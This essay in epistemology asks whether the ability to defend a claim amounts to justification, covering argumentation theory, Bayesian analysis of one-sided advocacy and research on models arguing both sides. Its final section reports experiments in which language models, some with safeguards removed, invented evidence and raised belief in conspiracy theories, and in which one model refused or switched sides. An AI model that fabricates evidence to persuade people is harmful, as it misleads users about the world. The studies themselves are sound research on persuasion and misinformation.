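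But the answer must actually be good. Leite rejects theories that make success depend on what some social group would accept. He counts Annis among their supporters, along with Richard Rorty, who once held that a person is justified if and only if he can convince his conversational partners. Leite points out that the listeners may be dense or confused and the speaker may be "silver-tongued but benighted". He therefore requires reasons that strongly support the belief, given how the world is. On his view, the facts also help determine which objections a person must be able to answer, so a person can fail to be justified even if nobody present thinks of the objection he can't answer.

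Besides having a good argument, the speaker must be sincere, and he must not already hold the belief for a bad reason, such as wishful thinking. He must also already have the materials for his defence. Andrew Wiles eventually proved Fermat's last theorem, a famous claim about whole numbers, but Leite says he didn't have that justification at the start, because he had to make discoveries to find it.

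If people must be able to defend their beliefs, each reason they give seems to need a further defence, which threatens an endless regress. In *A Localist Solution to the Regress of Epistemic Justification*, Leite says that people must be able to defend each of their reasons, but not all of them at once. Leite allows a speaker on a particular occasion to draw on considerations that the speaker responsibly and correctly takes there to be no reason to doubt. A confident speaker who doesn't notice a reason for doubt would not meet this condition, because he would be wrong that there is none.

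### Three theses about defence

The phrase "able to defend a claim" can express at least three theses about what makes a person justified in it:

1. **The production thesis.** The person can produce a defence of the claim.
2. **The actual-challenge thesis.** The claim survives the challenges that people actually make.
3. **The possible-challenge thesis.** The claim survives every challenge that anyone could make.

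None of the four philosophers accepts the production thesis as it stands. Even on Rorty's early view, justification required more than producing a defence, because a speaker can produce one that convinces nobody. If the standard for a defence is low, the thesis also implies that almost any talkative person is justified in believing almost anything.

Annis and Brandom are closest to the actual-challenge thesis, although both limit which challenges count. Annis counts only real doubts from appropriate people, and Brandom counts only challenges from people who are entitled to what they say. Under the thesis, a claim can survive by luck. For example, a historian's claim about a medieval tax might survive every actual challenge because only three people have read her book and none of them raised a difficult objection.

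Lehrer and Leite are closer to the possible-challenge thesis. Lehrer's sceptic may raise any objection she can think of, and in the second game she also benefits when the claimant's errors are corrected. Leite includes objections that nobody has raised, if the facts support them.

Taken literally, however, the possible-challenge thesis is too strong for justification. If the bird by the pond is plastic, a challenger could truthfully say so, and the woman would have no good answer. A challenger who may cite any truth could defeat any false claim, so only true claims would be justified. Lehrer can accept this for his second game because knowledge requires truth, but Leite can't, because he says that being justified doesn't guarantee being right. He has to exclude some true objections, and he doesn't say exactly which in his paper.

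### Dung's formal theory of argumentation

Computer scientists have formalized the idea of surviving challenges. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, starts from the idea that a rational agent's belief in a statement depends on whether the agent can defend the argument for it against counterarguments. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, calls the resulting theory the generally accepted formal foundation of the field.

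An argumentation framework has two parts, a set of arguments and a relation of attack between them:

AF = (AR, attacks)

Here AR is the set of arguments, and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs. Dung ignores what is inside the arguments. Someone else has to decide what the arguments are and which attack which, and the theory then determines which sets of arguments can stand together. Its main definitions are these:

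- **Attack.** A attacks B if the pair (A, B) is in the attack relation. This means that A is an objection to B. B may or may not attack A in return.
- **Conflict-free set.** A set S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- **Acceptable argument.** A is acceptable with respect to S if, for every argument B that attacks A, some argument in S attacks B. In other words, S defends A.
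- **Admissible set.** S is admissible if it is conflict-free and every argument in S is acceptable with respect to S.
- **Grounded extension.** Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

If there are finitely many arguments, one can find the grounded extension by starting with the empty set and applying F until the result stops changing. The first step collects the arguments that nothing attacks. The second adds the arguments that these defend, and so on.

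Dung illustrates this with two people whose countries are at war. The first says that their governments can't negotiate because the other's government doesn't recognise his (call this argument i₁). The second replies that the first government doesn't recognise hers either (a). The first then says that her government is a terrorist government (i₂), which is supposed to excuse his government's refusal. Arguments i₁ and a attack each other, and i₂ attacks a. Nothing attacks i₂, so the calculation goes:

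F(∅) = {i₂}

F({i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}

F({i₁, i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}

The grounded extension is {i₁, i₂}, so the first speaker wins by having the last word, the principle Dung set out to formalise. But nobody has shown that the accusation of terrorism is true. It counts as accepted because the framework contains no reply to it, and a single good reply could change the result.

The theory is a version of the actual-challenge thesis if AR contains only the arguments people have actually given, and closer to the possible-challenge thesis if AR contains every argument anyone could give. It has no place for sincerity in either case, because it represents arguments and attacks but not the people who make them.

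### The Nixon diamond

Without the accusation of terrorism, the quarrel has the same shape as a standard example called the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon, the American president, was both a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose that Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't. There are then two arguments:

- **A:** Nixon was a Quaker, so he was a pacifist.
- **B:** Nixon was a Republican, so he was not a pacifist.

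A and B attack each other, so attacks = {(A, B), (B, A)}. The set {A} is conflict-free because A doesn't attack itself. A's only attacker is B, and A attacks B, so A defends itself and {A} is admissible. By the same reasoning, {B} is admissible. But {A, B} is not, because its members attack each other. A reasoner may therefore adopt either argument and defend it against the other, but can't adopt both together.

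To find the grounded extension, start again with the empty set. Both arguments have an attacker, and the empty set contains nothing to attack it with, so neither argument is acceptable:

F(∅) = ∅

The calculation stops immediately, and the grounded extension is empty. Dung says a sceptical reasoner would accept nothing here. The sets {A} and {B} also satisfy F(S) = S, but the grounded extension is the smallest such set. For an argument to belong to it, the chain of defence must eventually reach arguments that nothing attacks. An admissible set can include an argument whose only defence is its own attack on its attacker.

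This formalizes the difference between defeating a rival and holding it off. A and B hold each other off. Brandom's shop customer can sometimes rely on holding off a challenge because he began with an entitlement, but neither argument about Nixon begins with one.

Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, who study legal reasoning, label arguments in three ways. An argument is *justified* if it belongs to every extension that the chosen version of the theory allows, *overruled* if a justified argument defeats it, and *defensible* if it is neither. There is only one grounded extension, and in the Nixon diamond it is empty. Neither argument is therefore justified, and no justified argument defeats either of them, so both are defensible. Both are also defensible if one uses the largest admissible sets, which Dung calls preferred extensions, because A belongs only to {A} and B only to {B}.

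So this theory already distinguishes defensible arguments from justified ones, but it uses both words in technical senses. An argument labelled "justified" may have a false premise that nobody has attacked, so it need not give anyone epistemic justification. The label "defensible" covers only arguments in the middle category, whereas a claim that is defensible in the ordinary sense may be supported by an argument labelled "justified".

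An argument's label can change even if its wording stays the same. Prakken describes a dispute about whether newspapers may report a politician's illness. The first speaker argues that they may not, because a person's health is private and the politician hasn't agreed to publication. Nobody has objected yet, so the conclusion is warranted. The second speaker accepts these premises but argues that the politician is a cabinet minister, that the disease might affect her work, and that newspapers may publish anything of public significance. The first speaker accepts those points. They now have two conflicting arguments and no reason to prefer either, so the first conclusion is no longer warranted.

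The first speaker then argues that the disease is unlikely to affect the minister's work, and that in such cases privacy has priority. If nobody answers this, his original conclusion is warranted again. In Prakken and Sartor's terms, his first argument went from justified to defensible and back to justified, while the second speaker's went from defensible to overruled. His argument regained its status because he gave a reason to rank one principle above the other. Schaefer thinks Brandom's account can't explain this kind of recovery.

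## The argument that a two-sided defence proves nothing, premise by premise

Annis, Lehrer, Brandom and Leite all connect being justified with answering challenges, so a model that can defend a claim and its denial looks like a counterexample to each of them. If p is a claim and not-p is its denial, the objection has five steps:

1. The system can defend p and not-p equally well.
2. A defence that would be equally good whether or not p is true is no evidence for p.
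3. So the system's defence of p is no evidence for p.
4. If defensibility were justification, the system would be justified in both p and not-p.
5. Nothing is justified in both, so defensibility is not justification.

The list contains two arguments, one about evidence (steps 1, 2 and 3) and one about what justification is (steps 1, 4 and 5). Someone could therefore accept that a defence on demand is no evidence for its conclusion and still think justification is a kind of defensibility.

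### What a strong defence is worth

Suppose a town has built a bypass, and a reader wants to know whether it reduced traffic in the centre. She has no idea, so she gives the claim that it did (p) a probability of 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1. She asks a model to argue for p, and it writes an essay. If the model would have written one whatever had happened to the traffic, the essay's existence is no more evidence for p than the sound of the faulty smoke alarm is evidence of fire, and her probability should stay at 50 per cent.

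But she can also judge how good the essay is. Suppose she counts each essay as strong or weak by some fixed standard, and that the model writes a strong one 90 per cent of the time when it argues for the true side and 60 per cent of the time when it argues for the false side. Then:

likelihood ratio of a strong defence = 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5

The odds of p rise to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent. The figures are illustrative, but the ratio is above 1 whenever the true side yields strong defences more often than the false side.

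A weak defence would change her probability of p more. Its ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25, which lowers the probability from 50 to 20 per cent. A strong essay has less effect because she should expect to get one 75 per cent of the time. On average, her probability stays at 50 per cent (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50), as it should, because deciding to read an essay is not evidence about traffic.

If she also asks for an essay arguing that the bypass did not reduce traffic, there are four possible results. The table below assumes that the same percentages apply to p and not-p, and that the two results are independent given the truth. That is, for someone who already knew which side was true, learning that one essay was strong would not change the probability that the other was.

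| Defence of p | Defence of not-p | Probability if p is true | Probability if p is false | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 | 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 | 6 | 86% |
| Strong | Strong | 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 | 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 | 1 | 50% |
| Weak | Weak | 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 | 1 | 50% |
| Weak | Strong | 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 1/6 | 14% |

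A strong defence of p alongside a weak defence of not-p is therefore good evidence for p, while two strong defences give the reader no reason to become more or less confident in p. In 42 per cent of cases, one essay is strong and the other is weak.

Now suppose the model gets better at arguing for false claims and writes a strong defence of them 88 per cent of the time. One strong defence then has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.02, which raises p to less than 51 per cent. A split has a ratio of (0.90 × 0.12) ÷ (0.88 × 0.10), or about 1.23, which raises p to 55 per cent, but only about 20 per cent of pairs split. A reader who sides with the strong essay when a pair splits and tosses a coin otherwise would have been right 65 per cent of the time before the model improved, and 51 per cent afterwards. So the critic doesn't need the two defences to be exactly equal, because step 3 is nearly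 true when they are nearly equal.

The assumption of independence may well be false. Detailed traffic counts from the town, for example, would provide more evidence for both essays. When strong essays tend to come in pairs, splits are rarer but more informative. In the extreme case, the false side yields a strong essay only when the true side does too, so a lone strong essay is always on the true side. At the opposite extreme, where strong essays coincide as rarely as the original percentages allow, the ratio for a split falls from 6 to 4.

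### Whether the two defences are equally good

Some people seem to fit step 1 too. Sententiae Antiquae's *Sophomore Sophistry* (2021) quotes James Boswell on his friend Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century writer, who sometimes defended opinions he knew were wrong in order to show off. When Johnson began a remark on the good or evil of card-playing, the actor David Garrick said, "he is thinking which side he shall take". Boswell thought someone could have provoked Johnson into arguing either side of almost any topic except the great truths of religion and morality.

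Boswell says, though, that Johnson chose wrong opinions that would best display his reasoning and wit, not that he argued both sides equally well. If Johnson argued most brilliantly when he was wrong, a brilliant argument from him was slight evidence against his conclusion.

A model can also be even-handed on average without defending both sides of any one question equally well. Suppose a model writes essays for and against 100 claims, half of which are true, and a grader marks each essay out of ten. Essays defending the true side all get 8, and those defending the false side all get 6. The essays for and against the claims both average 7, so the model looks balanced. But a reader who saw both marks for a claim could pick the true side every time from the higher mark.

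Two defences can be equally persuasive without being equally sound. Suppose one essay argues that 91 is prime because it is odd, doesn't end in five, and has digits that don't add up to a multiple of three. Another argues that 91 isn't prime because 7 × 13 = 91. The first essay's reasons are all true, and a hurried reader may find them convincing. If hurried readers divide evenly between the two, the essays are equally persuasive to them, but only the second is sound. Step 1 could therefore be true of persuasiveness and false of soundness. If the critic means persuasiveness, it follows at most that an essay's persuasiveness is no evidence for its conclusion, and the essay's contents may still be evidence.

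Even if the two defences are exactly equal, a gap also remains between step 1 and step 3. Step 1 compares a defence of p with a defence of not-p, whereas step 2 compares how good a defence of p would be if p were true with how good it would be if p were false. Suppose one essay argues that a certain medieval battle took place and another argues that it didn't. If it did, there will be graves and chronicles for both essays to discuss, so perhaps both are strong 80 per cent of the time and both are weak otherwise. If it didn't, there is less to discuss, and perhaps both are strong only 40 per cent of the time. The two essays are always equally good, but a strong essay is twice as likely if the battle took place as if it didn't. It is therefore evidence for the battle, even if it argues that the battle never happened.

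Such cases are probably unusual. For a question like the one about the bypass, where neither answer would leave much more material than the other, it is reasonable to infer from equal defences that they provide no evidence for either answer.

### The clever arguer

Step 2 is true by definition if "defence" covers everything the reader can observe, including the facts in the essay. How strongly those facts support the claim depends on how the writer chose them.

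In *The Bottom Line* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays him more, and the owner of box B bids higher. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond. Then he fills the space above with signs favouring B and leaves out any that favour A. One sign he lists is B's blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds.

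Yudkowsky says that the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. He contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer, who lists all the signs on both boxes and then writes that B has an 85 per cent chance of containing the diamond. She would have written a different number if the signs had been different, so her number is evidence about the boxes. A prompt that sets a model's side has the same effect as the winning bid, so someone who knows only the essay's conclusion learns only what the user asked for. The request might be weak evidence for the conclusion if, for example, users mostly ask models to defend what they already believe and are mostly right, but that evidence would come from the users.

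The blue stamp is still evidence, however. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, considers a buyer who can't see the boxes and relies on an arguer who must tell the truth but not the whole truth. If the buyer gave every true statement its usual weight, an arguer with enough signs to choose from could make him believe anything. Yudkowsky explains the problem with a coin. It is equally likely to be biased towards heads, so that it lands heads two times in three, or biased towards tails to the same degree. Each head doubles the odds that it is biased towards heads, and each tail halves them. Somebody tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. What the listener should conclude depends on how the speaker decided what to report:

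- If he would have reported those three tosses whatever they were, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1 in favour of a bias towards heads, a probability of 89 per cent.
- If he reports every head and no tails, the other seven tosses were tails. The odds are 8 ÷ 2⁷, or 1 to 16, a probability of about 6 per cent.
- If he gives the report only when the ten tosses make a bias towards heads more than 98 per cent probable, at least eight of them were heads, and the odds are at least 64 to 1.

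A defence on demand is closer to a fourth case, which Yudkowsky doesn't calculate. Suppose an advocate always argues for a bias towards heads and, if he has at least three heads, reports three of them at random. The probability of getting at least three heads in ten tosses is 99.7 per cent if the coin is biased towards heads and 70.1 per cent if it is biased towards tails. The ratio is therefore about 1.42, and the probability of a bias towards heads rises to only 59 per cent. Three heads from someone who chose the tosses in advance would have a ratio of 8.

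This supports an objection to Yudkowsky's first post that dkl9 (2023) raises in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*. For many false claims, a clever arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case, so a convincing case is usually more likely if the claim is true. According to dkl9, people who often find good-seeming arguments for falsehoods are "convinced by the wrong things".

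But if the advocate can toss the coin a hundred times, he is almost certain to find three heads whichever way it is biased, so the ratio is practically 1. A model trained on an enormous amount of writing about roads is more like this advocate. Three true facts in favour of the bypass are weak evidence if the model could have found three for almost any bypass. A careful count showing that traffic in the centre fell by half would be much stronger evidence, because the model could not have found a genuine count showing this if traffic had stayed the same.

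A listener can also learn from when an arguer stops. In a comment under his post about filtered evidence, Yudkowsky says that a listener's confidence should rise with each point the clever arguer makes and then drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because that shows he has no more points. This inference works only if the arguer stops because he has run out of points. If a model stops after 500 words because the user asked for that length, the listener can't tell from the ending how much more it could have said.

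Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss every unwelcome argument. Someone who already knows the best case for her own side has no reason to think the speaker is hiding new points that support it. A traffic engineer who has read all the studies can therefore give a one-sided essay's facts close to their full weight. A newcomer who has heard only one side needs to be careful, because she doesn't know what an opposing advocate would have added.

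### Inspecting an argument and trusting its source

In *The Life of Samuel Johnson, LL.D*, Boswell recalls Sir James Johnston saying in May 1784 that he ignored the arguments of barristers before the House of Commons because they were paid to speak. Johnson replied that "argument is argument", and that nobody can help heeding good arguments. He thought testimony was different, because a listener may disregard it if he knows the witness was paid. Borrowing a comparison from Francis Bacon, he likened testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which hits just as hard if a child shoots it.

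Johnson is clearly right about proofs. If a user orders a model to argue that 91 is not prime, and it replies that 7 × 13 = 91, anyone can check the multiplication, and the order doesn't make the result less certain. This is consistent with step 2. A correct proof can't exist if its theorem is false, so a reader who has checked a proof would not have been equally likely to see it whether or not the theorem was true. A comment under *The Bottom Line* gives rigorous, machine-verifiable proof as an example of a format that the clever arguer can't sabotage. The commenter adds that such proofs take a lot of work even in mathematics, that science may allow something similar if onlookers can verify the experiments, and that he has no answer for "squishier topics".

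The essay about the bypass is on one of the less exact topics. It gives facts that each lend some support to its conclusion, but other facts might outweigh them. A reader could confirm that every sentence is true and still be misled by what the essay left out. Facts left out of a valid proof can't mislead a reader this way, because the conclusion would still follow if they were added to the premises.

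*Argument Screens Off Authority*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, on the website Read the Sequences, explains when a listener can ignore who is speaking. Barry is a famous geologist and Charles is a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. If each makes a surprising statement about rocks without explaining it, a listener should trust Barry much more. But if both then give equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, Barry's advantage almost disappears. Yudkowsky's explanation is that true claims tend to have good arguments, which in turn tend to convince experts. The expert's belief is useful as a sign that good arguments exist, so a listener who already has them learns nothing more from it:

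P(claim is true, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(claim is true, given the argument)

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why authority still matters in practice. An argument is just impressive noise to a listener who doesn't understand it, and a good authority is more likely to know about any evidence on the other side. The second reason is especially important for a defence on demand. Knowing that somebody assigned the writer a side is no reason to doubt that 7 × 13 = 91, but it is a reason to wonder what the essay about the bypass leaves out.

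A listener who can't assess an argument may still infer from how well the speaker argues that he has more expertise than his opponent, and then that his conclusion is more likely to be true. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this indirect argumentative justification. In direct argumentative justification, the listener becomes justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they strongly support the conclusion.

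Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, but the other never does. Goldman thinks a novice who can't judge the rebuttals may still reasonably take this as an inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more. He is much more doubtful about quick and smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. In a footnote, he cites Scott Brewer's point that a speaker's demeanour is an especially untrustworthy guide when people pay high prices for a good one, as they did in the sophists' day.

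Even a genuine sign of expertise doesn't help much when one model writes both essays. A listener who infers expertise from the performance still has to infer from that expertise that the conclusion is true. If two human experts disagree, the one who knows more is more likely to be right. But the same model wrote the essays for and against the bypass, so its knowledge of traffic can't be a reason to prefer either conclusion. Step 3 is therefore roughly right about a listener who relies on the writer's apparent expertise. It is wrong about a listener who can check the argument and finds that it is a proof, and partly wrong about one who can check the facts but doesn't know what is missing.

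### Whether anything can be justified in both

Step 4 requires more than two equal defences. Two essays can be equal in quality because both are hopeless, in which case neither claim is defensible by any serious standard. And if justification required beating the rival claim, a system with two exactly equal defences would be justified in neither. In Lehrer's account, a person's claim beats a rival only if it is more reasonable for her to accept, and two claims can't each be more reasonable than the other.

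Step 4 also assumes that the model can be justified in a claim, although it need not believe either of its essays. The critic can avoid this problem by replacing the model with a person who uses its arguments and sincerely believes p on Monday and not-p on Tuesday. If being able to repeat a good essay were enough for justification, that person could have been justified in believing either claim on either day.

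Step 5 is true of justification all things considered. Goldman points out that a listener may have some initial entitlement to believe each of two speakers, but if she can see that they contradict each other, she can't be entitled, all things considered, to believe both. The figures for the bypass fit this. If the reader has only a strong defence of p, she should give p a probability of 60 per cent, and if her neighbour has only a strong defence of not-p, he should give not-p the same probability. Neither has made a mistake. Once they exchange essays, the two defences cancel out and both should return to 50 per cent.

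A speaker who can defend two contradictory claims shows only that being able to defend a claim is not *enough* to be justified in believing it. The ability might still be necessary, in which case nobody is justified in a belief they can't defend. Alston's example of seeing milk on the table challenges that view, but a model that argues both sides does not.

### What happens to the three theses

The argument refutes the production thesis, the view that a person is justified in a claim if they can produce a defence of it. If the standard for a defence is low enough that someone can meet it for both sides of a question, the thesis implies that they are justified in both. Samuel Johnson, who could argue either side of a question, would have been enough to show this. Language models mainly make it harder to dismiss such cases as rare.

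The actual-challenge thesis, on which a claim only has to survive the challenges people actually make, faces a serious problem but is not quite refuted. Suppose one user gets the essay in favour of the bypass and raises two objections, which the model answers. Another user does the same with the essay against it. Each claim has survived every challenge in its own conversation. A defender of the thesis could reply that the essay against the bypass is a challenge to the essay in favour, and that both belong to the same dispute. The two essays may then block each other, like the arguments about Nixon, and neither claim would be justified.

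This avoids the contradiction once somebody puts the two essays together. But the claim about the bypass can still count as justified just because, by luck, nobody asked for the other essay. Annis's version does better when the objectors are well informed, since an examiner who knew the case against the bypass would presumably raise it.

The possible-challenge thesis survives the argument if it excludes the true but unavailable objections that would make every false belief unjustified. Its supporter can deny step 1. A defence of p is complete only if it answers the strongest possible case for not-p. Opposite claims can't both have complete defences, because each defence would have to show that the other fails to establish its conclusion. At least one of the model's essays must therefore be incomplete, however good they both seem.

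The logician Ralph Johnson developed a similar requirement for independent reasons, which suggests that this reply is not just a trick to save the theory. In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002), he explains that the requirement grew out of his efforts to teach students to assess real arguments on controversial subjects. He thinks that an argument in the full sense has an "illative core", which gives reasons for the conclusion, and a "dialectical tier", which deals with objections and alternative positions. One of his examples is John Stuart Mill's defence of free expression in *On Liberty*. Mill argues that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that they are infallible. He then answers the objection that a government assumes no more infallibility when it forbids error than when it does anything else on its own judgement.

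Ralph Johnson gives three conditions for dealing with objections adequately. The arguer must describe them accurately, respond to them well, and choose the right ones. The essay claiming that 91 is prime fails the third condition because it rules out two, three and five as divisors but never mentions seven. Two essays about the bypass could fail it less obviously if, for example, one discussed only traffic in the centre and the other only traffic on the surrounding roads.

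The philosopher Trudy Govier objects that this requirement leads to an infinite regress. Replies to objections are arguments too, so they seem to need replies to their own objections, which she calls "a staircase that mounts forever". Ralph Johnson answers that he meant the requirement to apply only to the ideal case of an argument, and that whatever stops people from having to defend every premise forever should also stop this regress. He admits that he doesn't know how to decide which objections an arguer must answer, and calls this "uncharted territory". This is a serious gap, because his whole reply depends on which objections an arguer may leave out.

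A reader also can't tell whether a defence is complete just by reading it. A model that can write reasons for either side can also write replies to objections for either side, and the replies may be as fluent as the reasons. The reader has to check whether the replies work. If she can't, the possible-challenge thesis won't help her find out which of the two claims, if either, is justified, even if it is a correct account of what justification is.

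## How evenly models argue opposite sides

Step 1 of the critic's argument is that a model can defend a claim and its denial equally well. Researchers can measure "equally well" in at least four ways: how far each defence changes people's beliefs, how good people think it is, how accurate its claims are, and whether the model argues its side instead of refusing or giving up. Two defences could match on one measure and differ greatly on another. In experiments published in 2026, people who were unsure about a question moved about as far towards a falsehood as towards the truth, but the models made many more false claims when they defended the falsehood.

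### Conspiracy theories that people were unsure about

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against the theory. Participants sent the model up to ten messages and then rated their belief again.

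Starting with unsure people makes the two sides comparable. A convinced believer has little room to become more convinced, and believers differ from sceptics in many other ways. In Study 1, the average starting belief was 55, so people could move in either direction. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so the side against the theory was nearly always the true one. If that side were more persuasive, the result would be close to the truth advantage Aristotle predicted.

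Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that researchers had trained not to refuse harmful requests. On average, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Chance could easily explain the 1.5-point gap. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 4-point advantage for promoting the theory to a 1-point advantage for debunking it, so any truth advantage in average belief was probably small. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o, with its ordinary safeguards, and the changes were similar, a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. Step 1 is therefore roughly true of GPT-4o if it is about average changes in belief.

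The two sides also differed in a way the averages don't show. In Study 1, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some merit, while arguing against it persuaded fewer people but led more of them to abandon it. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, but they found it again in Study 4, which used different models.

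One participant in Study 2 thought there was a 49 per cent chance that the government was spraying "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for this, the participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent. A second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, reduced it to 10 per cent. In Study 1, similar corrections lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction had an unfair advantage, though, because participants had just read that the AI might have given them false information.

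Participants' ratings didn't consistently favour either side's arguments. In Study 1, they rated the strength of the arguments for the theory 4.11 out of 5 on average, and the arguments against it 3.84. They also said that the model arguing for the theory gave them more new information and seemed less adversarial. Study 2 had similar results. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies and excluded conversations in which the model didn't argue its side, the model arguing against the theory got higher overall ratings, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. These ratings combined strength, new information, collaborativeness and impartiality. The paper's discussion emphasises the ratings from the single studies and doesn't explain the reversal. The newer models in Study 4 may have argued differently, or excluding the failed attempts may have made a difference. Until somebody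 explains the reversal, the ratings are poor evidence that either side's arguments generally seem better.

A model can also change beliefs without having much evidence to offer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested people who held conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The experiment ran only 3 to 11 days after the attempt, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Conversations with a model still reduced belief by about 7 points compared with conversations about an unrelated topic. The model relied less on facts than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more on asking questions and advising caution. A similar experiment after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 found a reduction of about 7.5 points.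 Neither experiment had a model argue for the theories, so they can't show whether it would have been equally persuasive on the other side.

### False claims and misleading truths

The two defences were much less even in accuracy. Costello and colleagues used an automated system to extract factual claims from the conversations and check them against the internet, and counted claims scoring below 40 out of 100 as false. In Study 2, 22.8 per cent of the standard GPT-4o's claims in favour of a conspiracy theory were false, compared with 4.5 per cent of its claims against one. The gap was smaller for the version without safeguards, at 26.5 per cent compared with 11.8 per cent. An automated checker makes mistakes, but they could explain the standard model's fivefold difference only if they fell much more heavily on one side.

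This is a reason to separate Aristotle's claim about proof from his claim about persuasion. GPT-4o seems to have had more trouble finding true premises for the false side, as one would expect if Aristotle was right about proof. But the false side was about as easy to believe as the true one, at least for people who started out unsure and had only a few minutes to check what they heard.

The prompts in Studies 1 and 2 let GPT-4o invent evidence for either side, and its arguments for and against the theory were about equally persuasive. In Study 3, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims fell to 5.9 per cent when it argued for the theory and 4.0 per cent when it argued against it. Its arguments for the theory now raised belief by only 4.55 points, while its arguments against it still lowered belief by 10.98. This change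 is large, but the researchers hadn't registered a separate plan for Study 3 and treat its results as exploratory.

Part of the change came from the 14.8 per cent of conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory but didn't really try. In those conversations, it often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points. When the model did try, its effect was only 64 per cent as large as in Study 2.

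The paper's discussion puts the reduction down largely to the conversations in which the model switched sides, but a rough calculation gives them slightly less than half of it. For the overall average to be 4.55, the other conversations must have raised belief by about 7.8 points:

0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

The total reduction, from 11.9 points to 4.55, was about 7.4 points. About 4 of these came from the weaker effect when the model argued its side, and about 3 from its failure to argue that side in the remaining conversations.

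Even so, a model that mostly told the truth could raise belief in theories that were mostly false. Someone arguing that NASA faked the moon landings can truthfully say that NASA can't find its original recordings of the first moonwalk. This suggests a cover-up to a listener who doesn't know that film and other copies survive. Costello and colleagues call using true statements to mislead "paltering". In the quarter of Study 2 conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 11.5 points. Checking every sentence is therefore not enough to catch this, as with the one-sided essay about the bypass.

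### Models that won't argue one of the sides

If a model refuses to defend a claim but will defend its denial, it doesn't argue the two sides evenly, even if it could have argued both persuasively. Researchers therefore need to measure willingness separately from success. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) define a persuasion attempt as any content that appears meant to influence someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, even if it fails. They tested models on 600 topics, from harmless facts to incitement, using a second model to play the listener and a third to judge whether each message was an attempt. Many models were willing to attempt persuasion even on harmful topics.

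Costello and colleagues adapted this method for their experiments. In Study 2, the standard GPT-4o tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97 per cent of conversations and to debunk it in 99 per cent, so its safeguards made almost no difference. Study 4 used four models that were among the most capable available at the time, with their ordinary safeguards but with permission to invent evidence. The results when the researchers told each model to argue for the theory were:

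| Model | Average change in belief | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 21.4% | 3.6% |

When arguing against the theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude was therefore somewhat better at promoting conspiracy theories than at debunking them, and Gemini was the reverse. Of these three models, the one that made the fewest false claims also raised belief the most. Three models are too few to show that lying is a bad way to persuade, but the result suggests that a model can be persuasive without lying constantly.

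GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused in another 15.6 per cent. People who talked to it therefore ended up believing the theory less, on average, whichever side the researchers had assigned. This shows that developers can build a capable model that argues much more readily for the truth than against it on such topics. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would have argued badly for a conspiracy theory if it had been willing. A critic who says that models *can* defend both sides could reply that an unwilling model may still have the ability, just as a barrister who refuses a brief may be capable of winning it.

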